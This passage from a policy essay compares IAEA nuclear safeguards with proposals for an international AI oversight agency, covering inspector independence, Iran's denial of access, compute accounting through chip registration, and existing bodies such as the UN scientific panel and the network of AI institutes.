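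Accounts cover only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency was already visiting. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium by a method from the 1940s that most experts thought obsolete. Barnard and colleagues had feared this kind of failure, though they expected inspectors to miss a new idea rather than an old one. The IAEA responded by routinely collecting dust samples and by writing an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of those also had the protocol.

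Thirteen other states with little or no nuclear material have outdated agreements that suspend most of the IAEA's rights to information and inspection. The IAEA now declines to draw any conclusion about those states. An AI agency should do the same for companies that refuse access, because they would otherwise benefit from a report that mentions no problems.

### Whom the inspectors work for

Under the IAEA's Statute, staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. In hiring, the agency puts efficiency, competence and integrity ahead of a fair spread of nationalities. Most professional staff serve fixed terms, normally for no more than seven years. This rule brings in people with recent experience, but the agency loses some of its most practised inspectors. It also means that many staff will soon be looking for work, perhaps in their own country's nuclear industry.

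States can also influence inspections by rejecting individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran rejected several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. If an AI developer had the same right, it could keep out the tester who had found the most flaws in its last model.

The rule against outside instructions bars any single government from directing an inspector, but governments acting together through the Board can still direct the agency. Tariq Rauf, a nuclear policy expert interviewed by Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, points out that member states fund the agency and give its director general instructions.

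The director general may also want something from particular governments. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, who has led the agency since 2019, was running for UN secretary-general. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* explains that a candidate needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. Iran accuses the agency of biased reporting under American and European influence. Albeu's account doesn't show that Grossi's candidacy affected any report, but he was judging Iran's compliance while seeking the support of governments with strong views on it. Officials who hope to work for a company they regulate have much the same conflict.

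The agency's safeguards work is cheap for what it covers. In recent years its regular safeguards budget has been around €150 million, roughly twice UK AISI's budget, and it has employed somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The average was about 11 days per site, although sensitive plants get far more than a store with a few grams of material. AI testers could expect to need longer, because they would have to devise new tests for each generation of models, while an inspector can weigh plutonium in much the same way every year.

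Member states also supply the IAEA with expertise. Specialists from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, and from the European Commission helped it work out what a country would need to build a secret nuclear plant. The IAEA depends on its members for this advice, but rival countries have reason to correct one another. Engineers on loan from competing AI companies would be a weaker check on one another, because their employers would all benefit from a test that was quick and easy to pass.

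Members can weaken the IAEA by paying late. According to AllMind's automated summary of an IAEA report, overdue contributions in late 2025 were roughly €135 million, enough to threaten the payroll. A few large members could put similar pressure on an AI agency, as could five large developers if it depended on their fees.

The IAEA also has the two jobs that Congress separated in 1974. Its Statute requires it to help "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. In Hindustan Times' *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone*, Grossi describes balancing the two. His examples include inspections in Syria, radiotherapy for poorer countries and support for nuclear power. The last two give countries that don't want a bomb a reason to belong to the agency. An international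 AI agency might have to offer something similar, such as computing power or access to models, and would then be promoting the technology it was supposed to check.

### What happens when a state refuses

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows that inspectors' skill helps little when they cannot get in. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That uranium contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not said what happened to it.

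The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the sites that had not been attacked. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran was still allowing access to undamaged sites but had provided no reports on the others and no access to them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that by the autumn inspectors were seeing less and had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter.

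The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

A second war began in February 2026, and the agency acknowledges that attacks on nuclear sites created an unprecedented situation. If Iran expects more bombing, it has an obvious reason to refuse to tell anyone where its uranium is. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

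The IAEA could still report roughly how much uranium it had lost track of, because it had measured the stock before the attacks. An AI evaluator that lost access to a developer would know much less. The developer could train a new model the following month, and the evaluator's earlier records would not show what that model could do.

### Proposals to copy it

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often want different things. In April 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on AI ethics, argued in Wired for an independent global body that could require changes to generative AI models or halt their use. The IAEA has no comparable power over reactors, so the body she proposed would be stronger than the IAEA.

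Later that month Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI in The Economist. They wanted a neutral, non-profit organisation that would develop technical solutions as well as rules, with support from governments, large technology companies, universities and others. The agency would resemble the IAEA more as a meeting place for experts than as an inspectorate. It would involve the companies from the start, so its independence would depend on who paid for it and who chose its staff.

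Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI borrowed most directly from the IAEA's inspections. In "Governance of superintelligence", published six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help with enforcement. They wanted the authority to leave it to individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI system may say.

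Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Chowdhury, separated the possible jobs in "International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023). They described four institutions:

- A commission would establish what experts agree on.
- A governance organisation would set standards and might check whether countries follow them.
- A partnership between governments and companies would spread access to the technology.
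- A joint project would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models.

The second of these is the closest to the IAEA, but the joint project is closer to what Barnard and colleagues wanted, because its staff would learn by doing research. Ho and colleagues saw a risk that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models. The project would also need those companies to share their models. The Atomic Development Authority would not have needed such access from companies, because it would have owned the plants.

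In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called for mandatory testing of AI systems before release, independent audits and an international institution that could set standards and help with verification. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

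Twenty-two states signed a declaration along these lines in New York. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, from the Romanian outlet DCNews, reports that the signatories wanted qualified evaluators to get enough access to analyse the risks, but did not ask for research to slow down. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Stubb preferred a body within the UN but would consider other arrangements, so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved.

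In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). This is a narrower job than judging everything a model can do, and it would take less expertise. Inspectors could check fairly concrete facts, such as whether a computer holding a new model is cut off from the internet, and they might use seals and cameras, as the IAEA does, to keep checking between visits.

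UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states in November to agree by the following year on a framework with credible, independent monitoring, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, had already raised the standard objection in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), saying that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

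### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Barnard and colleagues were hopeful about nuclear control because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be vastly more difficult. A trained AI model is even easier to spread than clay. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The plutonium accounts reveal a theft because 8 kg is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

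AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the computing power used to train a model. Advanced chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. An agency could register the chips, inspect the data centres and treat any large unregistered one as a warning sign, as the Atomic Development Authority would have treated an unauthorised mine.

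A developer would need roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations used as a threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal and FRONTIER bills, which is too many chips to hide easily. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and manages 40% of that in practice, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations over the 90 days.

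Unlike 8 kg of plutonium, though, this number keeps changing. With chips five times as fast, about 6,400 would be enough. A developer willing to train for a year would need only about 8,000 of the original chips. Training methods also improve. If better methods accounted for all of the tenfold yearly fall in cost that Ball estimates, a model trained next year with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below the threshold, could match one that needed 10<sup>26</sup> this year. An agency would have to keep lowering the threshold.

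Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are being used for, not just where they are, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a translation service. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial answer in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. This would resemble material accounting, because inspectors would check a declaration against physical evidence without watching everything. But it would need chipmakers' cooperation and considerable technical development.

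Even perfect accounting would show only how much computing went into a model, and two models trained with the same computing power may have very different abilities. Uranium enriched to 90% is dangerous whoever made it, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment. With AI, somebody would still have to test the models, and those tests go out of date much faster than methods for measuring uranium, so the argument that inspectors must do research applies more strongly to AI than to most of the IAEA's work.

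### Inspecting states when the worry is companies

The IAEA makes its agreements with states. A private company may own the reactor, but its government has to keep national accounts of nuclear material and let the inspectors in. An AI agency on this model would depend on governments to make their developers cooperate. The United States could not offer inspectors a right to see unreleased models unless Congress created one, so it would still face the arguments over CAISI and licensed verifiers if it joined an international agency.

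An international agency would be better protected from interference by a single government. The White House could remove Collin Burns from CAISI within days, but no president could dismiss the head of an agency that answered to dozens of countries. Nor could a government easily order such an agency to withhold its report on a favoured company. A government could still block the agency's access, as Iran has done to the IAEA, or stop funding it.

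The agency would have less of an advantage over the companies, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts and the governments on its board might defend their own developers. Countries without a frontier developer could be more critical, but they would find it harder to tell whether a technical objection was sincere. If all the countries on the board relied on American or Chinese companies for AI systems, they might also hesitate to offend those companies.

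### The UN panel and the network of institutes

Two existing bodies do small parts of what an IAEA for AI would do. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Talks had begun by February of that year, when the Nordic countries welcomed them in the *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025), from Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel may not recommend particular policies or cover military uses. The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

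Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. These rules prevent one company or country from filling the panel. Unlike the EU panel's rules, however, they do not automatically exclude people who work for AI companies. The UN panel also has no right to see an unreleased model, so it depends mostly on what companies and researchers publish.

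The other body is a network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no treaty or inspectors. Its members' staff remain government employees under national rules on conflicts of interest, so the United Kingdom may let a tester judge a former employer when another member would not.

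The network works mainly on methods. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed no special permission because anyone could download it. Comparing results on the same model helps institutes learn which differences come from the model and which from how they ran the test. The IAEA needs to make a similar distinction when it sends samples to laboratories in several countries.

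The network could also make it harder for one government to hide a result. When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, UK AISI could still report on American models. This works only if at least two institutes can test the same unreleased model, and the developer decides whether they may. An institute's contract with the developer may also bar it from sharing its findings with the others.
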